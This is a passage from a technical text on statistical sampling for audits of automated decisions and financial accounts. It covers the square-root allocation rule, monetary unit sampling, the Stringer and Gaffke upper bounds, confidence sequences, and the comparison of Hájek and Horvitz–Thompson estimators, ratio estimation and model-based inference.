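An audit of the high band alone deliberately excludes all other decisions from review, but a design based on scores can also exclude decisions by accident. The scoring software may have failed on some cases, or may not cover a new type of claim. If the database records a missing score as zero, sampling in proportion to score gives those decisions a selection probability of zero.

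Suppose 10,000 of the month's decisions have no score, and so no chance of selection, and 5% of them are wrong. The estimate would be 500 errors too low on average, and the reviews would not reveal it. The auditor should put unscored decisions in a separate stratum and sample them at a rate based on a cautious guess. At the medium band's rate under Neyman allocation, the auditor would review about 40 of the 10,000. Decisions with a score of exactly zero, perhaps because of rounding, also need a minimum selection probability.

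### The square-root rule

In 1949, Hansen and Hurwitz, in *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling*, published a method for finding the probabilities that minimise the variance at a fixed cost. For an audit, suppose each decision has a probability pᵢ of being wrong and would do harm cᵢ if it were. The auditor wants to estimate the total harm, Σ cᵢyᵢ. Under Poisson sampling, the variance averaged over the possible errors is

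Σ cᵢ²pᵢ/πᵢ − Σ cᵢ²pᵢ.

Only the first sum depends on the design. If the expected number of reviews is n = Σ πᵢ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ cᵢ²pᵢ/πᵢ) × n ≥ (Σ cᵢ√pᵢ)²,

and the two sides are equal when πᵢ is proportional to cᵢ√pᵢ. This is the square-root rule. (Decisions to which it gives a probability above 1 form a take-all stratum.) Stratified samples of fixed size have cᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) in place of cᵢ√pᵢ, as in Neyman's rule, but the difference is slight when errors are rare.

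A decision's chance of review should rise in proportion to the harm an error would do, but only with the square root of the probability of error, so a decision ten times as likely to be wrong should get about 3.2 times the chance. A decision with a 1% chance of a £1,000 error and one with a 4% chance of a £500 error should therefore get the same chance of review, even though the second has twice the expected loss (£20 against £10).

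The same square root appears in surveys of minority populations. Kalton and Chen, in *Geographic Oversampling for Race/Ethnicity Using Data from the 2010 U.S. Population Census*, grouped census blocks by the percentage of residents who were Black. That percentage was about 46 times as high in the top group as in the bottom group, but the best sampling rate was 6.75 times as high, which is close to the square root of 46.

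How much the rule reduces variance depends on how the errors are distributed across strata. Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, consider a trait found in 5% of people. If half the people in a small stratum have the trait, and the stratum contains half of all cases, Neyman allocation reduces the variance by 15% compared with proportional allocation. If 40% of the people in the stratum have the trait, but it contains 80% of all cases, the reduction is 39%. The auditor therefore needs a score that is high for most of the errors, not just the obvious ones.

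The best probabilities also depend on what the auditor is estimating, as *Unequal probability sampling* points out. Suppose that in every band of the benefits example, 1% of decisions would do 100 times as much harm as the others if wrong. Sampling in proportion to √p times harm, rather than √p alone, cuts the variance of the estimated total harm by 96%. But it nearly doubles the variance of the estimated number of errors, making it slightly higher than in a uniform sample. An auditor who must report both figures may need a compromise between the two designs.

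### Sampling in proportion to expected errors

It may seem more natural to review decisions in proportion to p itself, so that a band expected to contain 40% of the errors gets 40% of the reviews. With strata, this means n_h = nW_hp_h/P, where P = Σ W_hp_h is the overall error rate. Substituting this into the variance of the stratified estimate gives

V = Σ W_h²p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h = (P/n) Σ W_h(1 − p_h) = P(1 − P)/n.

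This is exactly the variance of a uniform sample, whatever the number of bands and however much their error rates differ. (It assumes that the auditor has the right error rates, and again ignores the correction for sampling without replacement.)

In the benefits example, the bands get about 870, 783 and 348 reviews, from high to low. Reviewers find about 95 errors instead of nine, but the standard error is still 0.15 points. Nearly all the extra errors are in the high band, where each error found represents only 23 in the population. Each error found in the low band represents 2,300, and about 70% of samples contain no errors from that band. The low band now accounts for 80% of the variance.

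Sampling with probability proportional to size (PPS) works well for farms because a farm with twice the acreage grows roughly twice the corn. An automated decision is either right or wrong, so if its probability of error p is small, the standard deviation of the outcome grows roughly with √p. As in Neyman's rule, the best selection probabilities are proportional to this standard deviation rather than to p itself.

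Uniform sampling and sampling in proportion to p lie on either side of the square-root rule. If the auditor samples in proportion to p raised to a power g, the Poisson variance of the estimated rate is approximately

(1/n) (Σ W_hp_h^g) (Σ W_hp_h^(1−g)).

Replacing g by 1 − g only swaps the two sums, so the variance is the same at g = 0 and g = 1, and it is lowest at g = 1/2. The table gives results for the benefits example.

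| Review probability proportional to | Variance relative to uniform | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 100% | 9 |
| p^(1/4) | 63% | 17 |
| p^(1/2) | 53% | 34 |
| p^(3/4) | 63% | 61 |
| p | 100% | 95 |
| p^(3/2) | 495% | 155 |

An organisation that wants to correct errors as well as count them may reasonably choose a power above one half. At three quarters, it finds 61 errors and still has a much smaller variance than a uniform sample. Sampling in proportion to p is harder to justify, because the split of 1,150, 350 and 500 reviews in the previous section finds 119 errors with slightly better precision. Sampling in proportion to p also does badly when the score stops working. In the month when 1% of the low band is wrong, its standard error is 0.43 points, compared with 0.24 for a uniform sample.

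The extra errors do not necessarily help the auditor describe errors in general either. Kalton and Anderson also give a formula for estimating an average among members of a rare group, such as the average loss per wrong decision. It assumes two strata, equal variances among the group's members in each stratum, and the same cost for every case. Under these assumptions, sampling the strata in proportion to their error rates gives exactly the same variance as proportional allocation. The auditor has about ten times as many wrong decisions to study, but most come from the high band and provide little information about errors elsewhere.

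### Raw scores and error probabilities

The equal-variance result applies to true error probabilities, but many automated systems produce scores that only rank decisions by risk. Scores that are all ten times too high do no harm, because the auditor rescales the selection probabilities to fit the number of reviews, so only the ratios between scores matter. Raw scores are often compressed, with smaller ratios between them than between the true probabilities.

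Suppose the system gives average scores of 60, 30 and 10 to the high, medium and low bands. The high band's score is six times the low band's, while its true error rate is 100 times as high. Sampling in proportion to the raw scores then gives 55% of the uniform sample's variance, close to the minimum of 53%, because the scores already compress the differences in error rate about as much as taking square roots would. Taking the square roots of the scores as well makes the probabilities too even and raises the variance to 67%.

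Overconfident scores can be stretched rather than compressed. If they varied like p^(3/2), sampling in proportion to them would give about five times the variance of a uniform sample. Taking their square root first would give p^(3/4) and reduce the variance to 63% of the uniform sample's. An auditor who doesn't know whether the scores are compressed or stretched should therefore probably take the square root, since it raises the variance only modestly if they are compressed and lowers it greatly if they are stretched. Once earlier audits have produced enough reviews, the auditor can estimate the error rate in each score band and apply the square-root rule to those rates instead.

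## Monetary unit sampling in financial audits, from the 1960s

Auditors of company accounts needed a way to interpret samples that contain few errors or none. Around 1960 they found one in PPS sampling, which they used to select items with probability proportional to their recorded amounts. In the Netherlands, A. van Heerden published such a method in 1961. In the United States, Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells developed one with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and presented it in 1963. According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey of the field, Stringer's plan was apparently the original form of what auditors now call monetary unit sampling, or dollar unit sampling.

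The survey describes 55 audits of accounts receivable, the sums that customers owe a company. The median error rate was 2.4% of items, even though researchers had picked these audits for their many errors. In a quarter of the audits the rate was 0.4% or less. At a rate of 0.4%, about two thirds of samples of 100 items would contain no error. For an error-free sample, the usual estimate of the total error is zero, and so is its standard error. The auditor could instead estimate the correct total from the average correct amount in the sample, but that estimate changes from one error-free sample to the next because accounts differ in size. Stringer objected that for an auditor "all samples which include no errors should result in identical evaluations".

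An error in a large account can also distort the total far more than an error in a small one, and the larger accounts in these audits were more likely to contain errors.

### Sampling dollars instead of accounts

The auditor treats a ledger worth M dollars as a list of M separate dollars. To select n of them, the auditor computes the sampling interval I = M/n, picks a random starting point within the first interval and takes every I-th dollar. Reviewers check the whole item that contains each selected dollar. An item with book value bᵢ therefore has an inclusion probability of πᵢ = bᵢ/I.

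For a ledger of $10 million and 100 selections, the interval is $100,000. If the random start is 37,000, the auditor selects the 37,000th dollar, the 137,000th, the 237,000th and so on. A $50,000 account has a 1 in 2 chance of review, and a $500 account has a 1 in 200 chance. Any account above $100,000 is certain to contain a selected dollar, so the auditor puts it in a take-all stratum and recalculates the interval for the rest.

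The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017), written for the bodies that check EU spending, gives an example with €49.4 million of spending and five reviews, which gives a cut-off of €9.88 million. Two projects, together worth €21.9 million, exceed the cut-off and go into the take-all stratum. That leaves €27.5 million for three selections and a new interval of €9.16 million. If another project exceeded the new interval, the auditor would move it to the take-all stratum too and recalculate.

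For each selected dollar, the auditor records the taint, which is the item's error divided by its book value. If an account recorded at $50,000 should have been $30,000, its taint is 0.4, and the auditor counts the selected dollar as 40% wrong. The estimated total error is I × Σ Tⱼ, where Tⱼ is the taint of the j-th selected dollar. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, because an item's error divided by its inclusion probability is Tᵢbᵢ/(bᵢ/I) = I × Tᵢ. In the Commission's example, the taints of the three smaller projects add up to 0.0475, which gives an estimated error of €435,000. The auditor adds the €57,000 of errors found in the two large projects, for a total of about €492,000.

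Selecting dollars at regular intervals can give misleading results if errors recur at the same spacing, so under the guidance, auditors first put the list in random order. Auditors also use cell sampling, which picks one random dollar from each interval, and sieve sampling, which draws a random number between 0 and the interval length I for each item and selects the item if the number is no larger than its book value. Sieve sampling is a form of Poisson sampling, so the number of reviews varies. Horgan (1998), in *A Comparison of Lahiri and Sieve Sampling with Traditional MUS Methods*, drew repeated samples from a ledger of 3,711 customer accounts, aiming for 100 reviews in each. Sieve sampling selected between 74 and 125 accounts, and cell sampling between 96 and 100.

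Official rules leave auditors considerable choice. American auditing standards in the 1980s did not require statistical sampling. The European Commission's guidance also allows non-statistical samples, which for 2014–2020 had to cover at least 5% of projects and 10% of spending. According to the guidance, auditors can't determine the precision of such a sample. For 2021–2027, EU law provides for standard, ready-made sampling methods, according to a later regulation.

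### The Stringer bound

An auditor of accounts usually wants an upper limit on the total overstatement, to compare with the largest error that readers of the accounts could tolerate. Let uⱼ be the 95% upper limit on an error rate when a sample of n contains j errors, and put the taints in descending order, so that T₁ is the largest of the m taints found. The Stringer bound is

M × [u₀ + (u₁ − u₀)T₁ + (u₂ − u₁)T₂ + … + (uₘ − uₘ₋₁)Tₘ].

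If every taint were 1, this would reduce to M × uₘ, the usual upper limit on the number of wrong dollars. Smaller taints shrink each step. The term u₀ allows for errors that the sample missed, on the assumption that the affected dollars are wholly wrong.

Suppose the auditor selects 100 dollars from the $10 million ledger and finds one item overstated by 40%. Many auditors take the limits from the Poisson distribution, which gives u₀ = 3.00% and u₁ = 4.74%. The bound is then

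$10 million × (3.00% + 0.4 × 1.74%) ≈ $370,000.

Exact binomial limits of 2.95% and 4.66% give $363,000 instead of $370,000. The direct estimate of the overstatement is only $40,000. Of the $370,000, $300,000 would remain if the sample contained no errors. That amount is the same for every error-free sample of 100, as Stringer wanted.

### Normal intervals when errors are rare

For the same sample, the standard error is also $40,000, so the usual normal approximation puts the 95% upper limit at $106,000. This is much lower than Stringer's limit, but limits calculated this way are too low far more often than they should be. Kaplan identified the cause in 1973. Most items have an error of exactly zero and a few have large errors, so the estimate divided by its standard error does not follow the expected distribution. As with simple error counts, low estimates come with small standard errors.

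In 1975, Neter and Loebbecke tested the usual confidence intervals on populations built from real audit data. From one population they drew 600 samples of 100 dollars each and computed intervals that should have contained the true total 95.4% of the time. The intervals contained it in only 17.5% of samples when 0.5% of items were wrong, about half when 1% were wrong, and 92% when 30% were wrong.

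Frost and Tamura later simulated overstatements that varied widely in size, following an exponential distribution. They recorded how often the true total lay above a 95% interval, which should happen 2.5% of the time. They varied the sample size from 50 to 800 and the error rate from 1% to 16%, but this frequency depended almost entirely on their product, the expected number of errors in the sample.

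| Errors expected in the sample | True total above the interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 8 | 14% |
| 16 | 10% |
| 32 | 7% |
| 128 | 4.5% |

In the benefits example, with about nine errors expected, the interval for an error count is too low in almost 5% of months. The interval for the pounds paid in error would be too low in about 13% of months if the errors varied in size as in this simulation.

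### How cautious the Stringer bound is

The Stringer bound errs in the other direction, by being too high. Berger, Chiodini and Zenga (2020), in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, simulated a ledger of 10,000 items in which 2% were wrong, with taints between 0.1 and 0.3. With 100 selections, the bound exceeded the true total in all 1,000 samples. It averaged 3.9 times the 95th percentile of the estimates, whereas a well-calibrated limit would be close to that percentile. With 500 selections, 10% of items wrong and taints between 0.5 and 0.7, the ratio was 1.08. A bound that is too high may lead the auditor to reject sound accounts or demand more checks.

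Berger and colleagues propose a tighter limit, based on a method called empirical likelihood. It averaged 1.2 times the benchmark in the first of these ledgers and covered the true error in 98% of samples. But when a tenth of the wrong items were wholly wrong, it covered the true error in 86% of samples, while the Stringer bound covered it in all of them. Empirical likelihood also gives no limit when the sample contains no errors, the case that led Stringer to his method.

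Statisticians have proved little about the Stringer bound. Pap and van Zuijlen (2000) summarise the main results in *Modified Stringer bounds*. As the sample grows, the coverage of a 95% bound approaches Φ(1.645r), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is a ratio that depends on the taints. Because r is never below 1, this limit is never below 95%. For the first of Berger and colleagues' ledgers, r is about 1.12 and the limit is about 97%. Most of the excess coverage at 100 selections must therefore come from the allowance for wholly wrong dollars that the sample missed, which matters less as samples grow.

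In 1992, Peter Bickel proved a minimum coverage for the bound at ordinary sample sizes, under certain conditions on the taints. For a 95% bound and 100 selections, that minimum is only 0.95¹⁰¹, or about 0.6%. Simulations show far better coverage, but *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) still listed the bound's true coverage as unknown at the confidence levels auditors use.

Pap and van Zuijlen recommend a simpler method, "my dollar right or wrong", which has a firm guarantee. For each taint T, a computer classifies the dollar as wholly wrong with probability T and wholly right otherwise. The auditor then applies the exact binomial limit to the number of wrong dollars. In the worked case, the limit is $466,000 with probability 0.4 and $295,000 with probability 0.6. It averages $363,000, the same as the binomial Stringer bound. However, two auditors with identical findings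 could reach different conclusions, which would be hard to defend to a client.

A newer method, proposed by Norbert Gaffke in 2005, avoids this lottery. Its limit is the 95th percentile of a weighted average of the taints and one extra value of 1, where the weights are random and every set that adds up to one is equally likely. Gaffke could not prove that the limit covers the true mean at least 95% of the time. Vlassis and Thomas (2026) proved it for independent observations in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. In the worked case, Gaffke's limit is about $344,000, roughly 5% below the binomial Stringer bound.

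Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, compared several intervals for averages of values between 0 and 1, and Gaffke's was always the narrowest in their simulations. In large samples it becomes as narrow as the interval based on the normal approximation. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) comes with free software that computes Gaffke's interval. An auditor who wants a guaranteed limit should probably now use it. But the proof assumes that the auditor selects dollars independently, and selecting every nth dollar doesn't meet that condition.

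### Confidence sequences and early stopping

All these limits assume that the auditor fixes the number of reviews in advance. Many auditors would rather look at the results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. With ordinary 95% intervals, every look is another chance to stop at an interval that misses the true value, so coverage falls below 95%. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each review, built to have at least a 95% chance of all containing the true value. The auditor can stop at any point, for any reason, and report the latest interval.

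*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) constructs such sequences for accounts. Let sᵢ be item i's share of the total book value and m the misstated share of that total, so m = Σ sᵢTᵢ. The auditor draws items one at a time, giving each unreviewed item a probability qᵢ of being next, and calculates Z = sᵢTᵢ/qᵢ for the item drawn.

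For every possible value of m, a computer plays an imaginary betting game that starts with $1. If that value is the true one, the average of Z on the next draw is r, which is m minus the misstatement already found. After each review, the computer multiplies the money in the game by

1 + λ(Z − r),

where λ is a bet chosen before the draw and small enough that the money can't become negative. The game is fair if the value of m is the true one. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor discards each value of m whose game has reached $20, and the values left form the 95% confidence set.

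How much this flexibility raises the limit depends on the bets. Suppose that 100 dollars selected independently from the $10 million ledger are all correct, and that the computer bets against high values of m. With the largest bet allowed, each correct dollar multiplies the money by 1/(1 − m). After 100 reviews, the money has reached $20 for every m above 2.95%, so the limit is $295,000, the same as the binomial limit for an error-free sample. But one wholly wrong dollar would have permanently reduced the money to zero. With half that bet, a wholly wrong dollar only halves the money, but the limit after 100 correct dollars rises to $573,000. Shekhar and colleagues adjust the bets as results arrive.

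They also use predictions from an AI system that has read the documents behind each transaction. If the auditor knows that every predicted taint is within, say, 10% of the true one, the best plan is to draw items in proportion to book value times predicted taint. If the accuracy is unknown, the auditor draws in proportion to book value alone and uses the predictions to adjust Z. The adjustment averages zero whatever the predictions are, so the interval remains valid. Its size depends on how well the predictions have matched the reviews so far, so poor predictions have little effect.

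In the simulations, large transactions were on average between 10 and 1,000 times the size of small ones, and the audit stopped when the interval was 5 percentage points wide. Sampling by book value gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling in all four settings, and the advantage was greatest when few transactions were large. Uniform sampling had to continue until every transaction had been reviewed, unless the auditor also used the limits known with certainty from the amounts already checked. Predictions within 10% of the truth reduced the number of reviews further. Predictions of unknown accuracy saved many reviews when they correlated strongly with the true taints, and fewer as the correlation weakened.

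These simulations provide little evidence about rare errors, because every transaction was misstated to some degree. The condition for sampling by predicted taint also fails for decisions that are either right or wrong. A correct decision has a taint of zero, so a prediction within 10% of it must also be zero, which means the AI system would already have to identify the correct decisions. A predicted 3% chance of error is useful but doesn't meet this condition.

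### When harm replaces dollars

An auditor of automated decisions can replace each book value with hᵢ, the harm the decision would do if it were completely wrong. If the auditor reviews n decisions and H is the total possible harm, decision i is included with probability nhᵢ/H, and its taint is the share of hᵢ that reviewers find. The Stringer bound and Gaffke's limit then apply to the total actual harm. If every decision could do the same harm, the design is a uniform sample.

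Suppose the decisions in the benefits example pay out £500 million. With 2,000 reviews, the interval is £250,000, so an award of £500 has a 1 in 500 chance of review and one of £5,000 has a 1 in 50 chance. The square-root rule also uses the risk score, which this design ignores, and is usually more precise. But under that rule a large error in a low-risk decision could add more than one interval to the estimate, and the simple limits on taints no longer apply. Confidence sequences still apply, but the bets must be small because Z could be very large.

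The most serious problem is that decisions recorded at zero, such as a refused claim that pays £0, have no chance of review under this design. Financial auditors examine zero balances separately. A benefits auditor could do the same with refusals, or could base each claim's chance of selection on the amount claimed instead of the amount paid.

Understatements cause a related difficulty. Suppose a claimant receives £100 but should receive £1,000. The award has a 1 in 2,500 chance of review, and its taint is −9, outside the range from 0 to 1 that the limits require. If the auditor selects it, this one case changes the estimate by £2.25 million. A common adjustment to the Stringer bound subtracts understatements from overstatements. In Berger and colleagues' simulations with 500 selections, the adjusted bound covered the true net error only 68% of the time when 2% of items were overstated and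 10% understated.

The auditor can avoid much of this by using each claimant's maximum possible entitlement as the size and reporting overpayments and underpayments separately. Neither error can then exceed the size, so both taints stay between 0 and 1.

Many decisions, such as removing a post, have no recorded amount to measure the harm of an error. The annotated *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* describes a 1974 paper by Goodfellow, Loebbecke and Neter that listed units without a dollar value as a weakness of these methods. The auditor has to assign harm scores, and the total depends on them. If reviewers find that a removal did three times the harm its score allowed for, the taint is 3 and the upper limit loses its guarantee, so the scores should reflect the worst plausible harm. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate remains unbiased even then. An organisation that later revises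 its view of the harm can recalculate the total from the same reviews without bias, though usually with less precision.

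## Ratio estimation after Basu's objection of 1971

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is right on average, yet every estimate it can give may be absurd. Basu (1971) showed this in *The Circus Example* with a story about elephants. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing only one. An elephant called Sambo was of average weight three years earlier, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this is not random sampling. They compromise on a plan that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4900.

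In Basu's example, a circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing only one. The statistician's sampling plan selects Sambo, an elephant of about average weight, with probability 99/100 and each of the others with probability 1/4,900. The draw picks Sambo. The owner wants to report 50 times Sambo's weight, but the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is only 100/99 of Sambo's weight, and the statistician loses the job. If the draw had picked Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

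Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the herd weighs 200 tonnes. The estimate is then about 4 tonnes with probability 99% and 19,600 tonnes with probability 1%. It averages exactly 200 tonnes, but its standard error is about 1,950 tonnes. *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) points out that the estimate is far from the true total in every possible sample.

An estimator that is right on average can still be far off for a particular sample when the selection probabilities are unrelated to the outcomes. Estimating the share of correct decisions under Poisson sampling has a milder form of this problem. If the auditor in the benefits example uses the square-root rule, the standard error is 0.11 percentage points for the share of wrong decisions but 2.6 points for the share of correct ones. In about four months out of ten, the auditor would report that more than 100% of decisions were correct.

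### Hájek's reply

Jaroslav Hájek replied in a comment on Basu's essay, which Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, recount. He recommended combining the estimator with a known amount xᵢ that is roughly proportional to the outcome and has a known total X:

Ŷ = X × (Σ yᵢ/πᵢ)/(Σ xᵢ/πᵢ),

with both sums over the sample. When the sample is a single elephant, its selection probability cancels. If xᵢ is the weight three years ago and Jumbo has grown by 5% since, the owner adds 5% to the herd's old total.

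Setting every xᵢ to 1 gives what statisticians now call the Hájek estimator. For an error rate, it is the weighted sum of errors divided by the sum of the weights:

p̂ = (Σ yᵢ/πᵢ)/(Σ 1/πᵢ).

In the circus example, the ratio estimator gives 50 times the weight of whichever elephant was drawn, which is the estimate the owner had proposed. If Sambo were no longer average, the estimate would be poor but not absurd.

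### Bias and linearised variance

Write N̂ for the sum of the weights, which estimates the number of decisions N. The error of the Hájek estimator is

p̂ − p = (1/N̂) Σ (yᵢ − p)/πᵢ.

The sum on the right averages zero over repeated samples, so the only source of bias is the division by N̂, which varies from sample to sample. In a large sample N̂ is close to N, and replacing one by the other gives the linearised variance. Under Poisson sampling it is

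V ≈ (1/N²) Σ (yᵢ − p)²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ,

summed over the population. The Horvitz–Thompson variance has yᵢ² where this has (yᵢ − p)². To estimate it, the auditor adds up (yᵢ − p̂)²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ² over the reviewed decisions and divides by N̂².

The product p̂N̂ is the Horvitz–Thompson total, which averages pN, so the bias of p̂ equals −Cov(p̂, N̂)/N. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard errors in size, so the size of the bias divided by the standard error of p̂ is at most the standard error of N̂ divided by N. In the benefits example, this limit is 2.6%. The actual bias is far smaller, about two errors in 4,600, and it shrinks faster than the standard error as the sample grows.

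### When Hájek beats Horvitz–Thompson

Let ỹ be the population average of the outcomes, with each decision weighted by (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ so that the decisions least likely to be reviewed count most. Subtracting one estimator's variance under Poisson sampling from the other's shows that the Hájek estimator has the smaller variance when ỹ is more than half of the plain average p.

For correct decisions in the benefits example, ỹ is 99.8%, well above half of 99.5%, and Hájek's formula cuts the standard error from 2.6 points to 0.11. For wrong decisions, ỹ is 0.18%, slightly below half of 0.46%. Horvitz–Thompson is then better, but by so little that both standard errors round to 0.11. An auditor therefore risks little here by always using the Hájek form, and the shares of right and wrong decisions then add up to 100%. (In a stratified sample with fixed numbers of reviews, the weights already add up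 to N and the two estimators are identical.)

Datta and Polson, citing a standard textbook, say that Hájek's estimator does better when the outcomes are all close to their average, when the sample size varies, or when large outcomes have small selection probabilities. Horvitz–Thompson does better when outcomes are close to proportional to the probabilities. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, simulated both cases with 500 samples of 50 from a population of 2,000. When outcomes were roughly proportional to size, the average error was 4.63 for Horvitz–Thompson and 5.05 with the weights rescaled to add up to the population size. When they added 400 to every outcome, the Horvitz–Thompson error rose to 8.97, while the error with rescaled weights stayed at 5.05, because adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to their weighted average.

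The intervals around the rescaled estimates were as wide as those for Horvitz–Thompson, which made them unreliable. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it 89.6% of the time in the first population and 99.8% in the second. An auditor who switches to the Hájek estimator also has to switch to its variance formula.

A compromise is to divide by (1 − λ)N + λN̂, which gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator when λ = 0 and the Hájek estimator when λ = 1. Trotter and Tukey proposed this form in 1956. Khan and Ugander showed in 2023 that choosing λ from the data gives a lower variance in large samples than either estimator. Under Poisson sampling, the best λ is ỹ/p, which is about 0.4 for the errors in the benefits example.

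### Audit targets that are ratios

Many of the rates that auditors report are ratios, and some have denominators that nobody can look up. Suppose a small agency refuses 1,000 claims in a month and approves 9,000. The auditor draws a Poisson sample in which a refusal is more likely to be selected if its score suggests a mistake, and finds the following.

| Reviewed decisions | Weight | Reviews | Claimant was eligible |
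|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, high score | 5 | 84 | 24 |
| Refused, low score | 20 | 31 | 3 |
| Approved | 100 | 88 | 83 |

The estimated number of wrong refusals is 24 × 5 + 3 × 20 = 180. Dividing by the 1,000 refusals on record gives 18.0%, with a standard error of 4.0 points. The weights of the reviewed refusals add up to 1,040, and dividing by that gives 17.3%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The second figure is a little more precise, even though the auditor knows the true number of refusals, because a sample with too many refusals tends to contain too many wrong ones, and dividing by the sum of the weights partly corrects for this.

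The false positive rate is the share of eligible claimants whom the system refused. Its denominator is unknown, because only a review can establish who was eligible. The auditor estimates it as 180 + 83 × 100 = 8,480, so the rate is 180/8,480, or 2.1%. For any ratio R = Y/X, the linearised variance under Poisson sampling is

V ≈ (1/X²) Σ (yᵢ − Rxᵢ)²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ.

Here xᵢ is 1 for an eligible claimant and yᵢ is 1 for an eligible claimant whom the system refused. The estimated standard error is 0.5 points.

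Errors per pound are a ratio too. If the 88 reviewed approvals paid £44,000, including £3,000 in error, the error rate is 6.8%. Simple expansion, which multiplies the errors found by their weights, gives an estimate of £300,000 in overpayments. If the agency's records show £4.7 million of payments, the ratio estimate is 6.8% of that, or about £320,000.

### Ratios to a known amount

Under simple random sampling, Cochran's condition says when the ratio estimate is the better of these two. The correlation between the known amounts and the errors has to exceed

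½ × (σₓ/μₓ)/(σᵧ/μᵧ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the amounts x and the errors y. The condition comes from comparing the variance of yᵢ − Rxᵢ with that of yᵢ. Norris applied it to claims that are each wholly valid or wholly invalid, with errors equally likely at every amount. The ratio estimate was then more likely than not to be better at any error rate, though with less confidence when errors were very rare.

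However, the gain can be tiny. In this setting, the ratio reduces the variance by at most the share of claims that are invalid, so by at most 2% if 2% are invalid. The ratio helps far more when the auditor wants the total of the valid amounts, because these closely follow the amounts claimed. If 2% of claims are invalid and the claims' standard deviation equals their mean, simple expansion has about 25 times the variance of the ratio estimate. Norris also warns that intervals based on ratios can fall short of their stated coverage in audit populations, and recommends first simulating the planned audit at several plausible error rates.

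### Design-based and model-based inference

Basu's elephant example is part of a wider dispute about where the probabilities in a confidence interval come from. In design-based inference, the outcomes are fixed numbers and the only randomness is in the draw of the sample. In model-based inference, the sample is fixed once drawn, and the outcomes are treated as random, following a statistical model of how they arise. The statistician knows the sampled outcomes and uses the model to predict the rest.

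Richard Royall set out the model-based approach in 1970 and called for a return to purposive selection. Brewer's *The Third Controversy* describes the paper as a considerable shock and says it considered the same issues as Neyman had in 1934 but reached the opposite conclusions. If outcomes are proportional to size apart from random variation, the most precise sample consists of the largest units. By 1973 Royall had withdrawn his most extreme recommendation, which was to select those units. In a later analysis of hospitals, he noted that choosing the largest is often unwise because the model may be wrong. An audit of only the highest-scoring decisions carries the same risk.

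Model-based statisticians have a good argument about unlucky samples. *Some History of Using Models in Survey Sampling* (Valliant, 2025) points out that a particular sample doesn't look like the average of all possible samples, and that an estimate can be biased given the sample actually drawn. In the benefits example, a uniform sample of 2,000 should contain 40 decisions from the high band. If it contains 50, and 10 fewer from the low band, the expected estimate rises from 0.46% to 0.51%. The auditor can see this imbalance before reviewing any decisions, so it makes little sense to ignore it just because other samples would have erred the other way. *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice* (Rao, 2011) explains that design-based statisticians can respond by considering only samples with a similar imbalance.

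The best-known evidence against relying on models came from Hansen, Madow and Tepping in 1983. They simulated a population that departed from the assumed model too slightly for routine checks to detect, and sampled its strata at very different rates. With samples of 100, the model's 95% intervals covered the true mean about 70% of the time, while intervals that used a model but kept the selection weights covered it 94.4% of the time. Hansen and colleagues required only that the estimate approach the truth as the sample grows, whether or not the model is right. The Hájek estimator meets that standard under ordinary conditions. Hansen and colleagues did not require exact unbiasedness, which they wrote "often results in much larger MSE [mean squared error] than necessary".

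Roderick Little replied that statisticians should use only models whose estimates have this property. For example, a model with a separate mean for each stratum gives the ordinary stratified estimate. Rao objected that it is unclear how to find such models for more complicated designs. Joseph Sedransk later called the ratio estimator in the 1983 study a "straw man" and suggested that modern methods of checking models might have prevented the failure. Rao (2011) replied in *Rejoinder* that the conclusions also hold when one conditions on the sample drawn, but agreed that the example is worth re-examining with the newer methods.

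In other simulations, Zheng and Little fitted flexible curves to samples drawn with probability proportional to size. These models usually had smaller errors than the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, with little bias. But Breidt, Claeskens and Opsomer found that in stratified samples a similar curve did at least as well, and sometimes much better, when combined with the selection weights. This combination, called model-assisted estimation, is a compromise between model-based and design-based estimation.

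Hansen and colleagues accepted that models are useful for planning samples and for analysing small ones. *Discussion of "Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular"* (2011) observes that it is not always clear how large a sample must be to do without them. The benefits example shows why. Suppose the low band's error rate has doubled to 0.2%, so that the month contains 5,400 errors. A model-based auditor assumes that the bands' error rates have kept their old proportions to one another, and multiplies the old total of 4,600 by the ratio of errors found to errors expected. With the Neyman split of 2,000 reviews, the resulting estimate averages about 4,745, which is 655 too few. Despite this bias, its root mean squared error is about 1,020 errors, against 1,350 for the unbiased stratified estimate.

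With 20,000 reviews split in the same way, the bias is unchanged. The model's root mean squared error is about 700, against 430 for the stratified estimate, and the model's 95% interval contains the true value in only about a quarter of months. At this sample size, reviewers would find about 21 errors in the low band where the model predicts ten, so a careful auditor would probably notice. The model helps the auditor most when the sample is too small to test it. With 2,000 reviews, reviewers would find about two errors in that band where the model predicts one, which could easily be chance.

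### The 2026 reassessment

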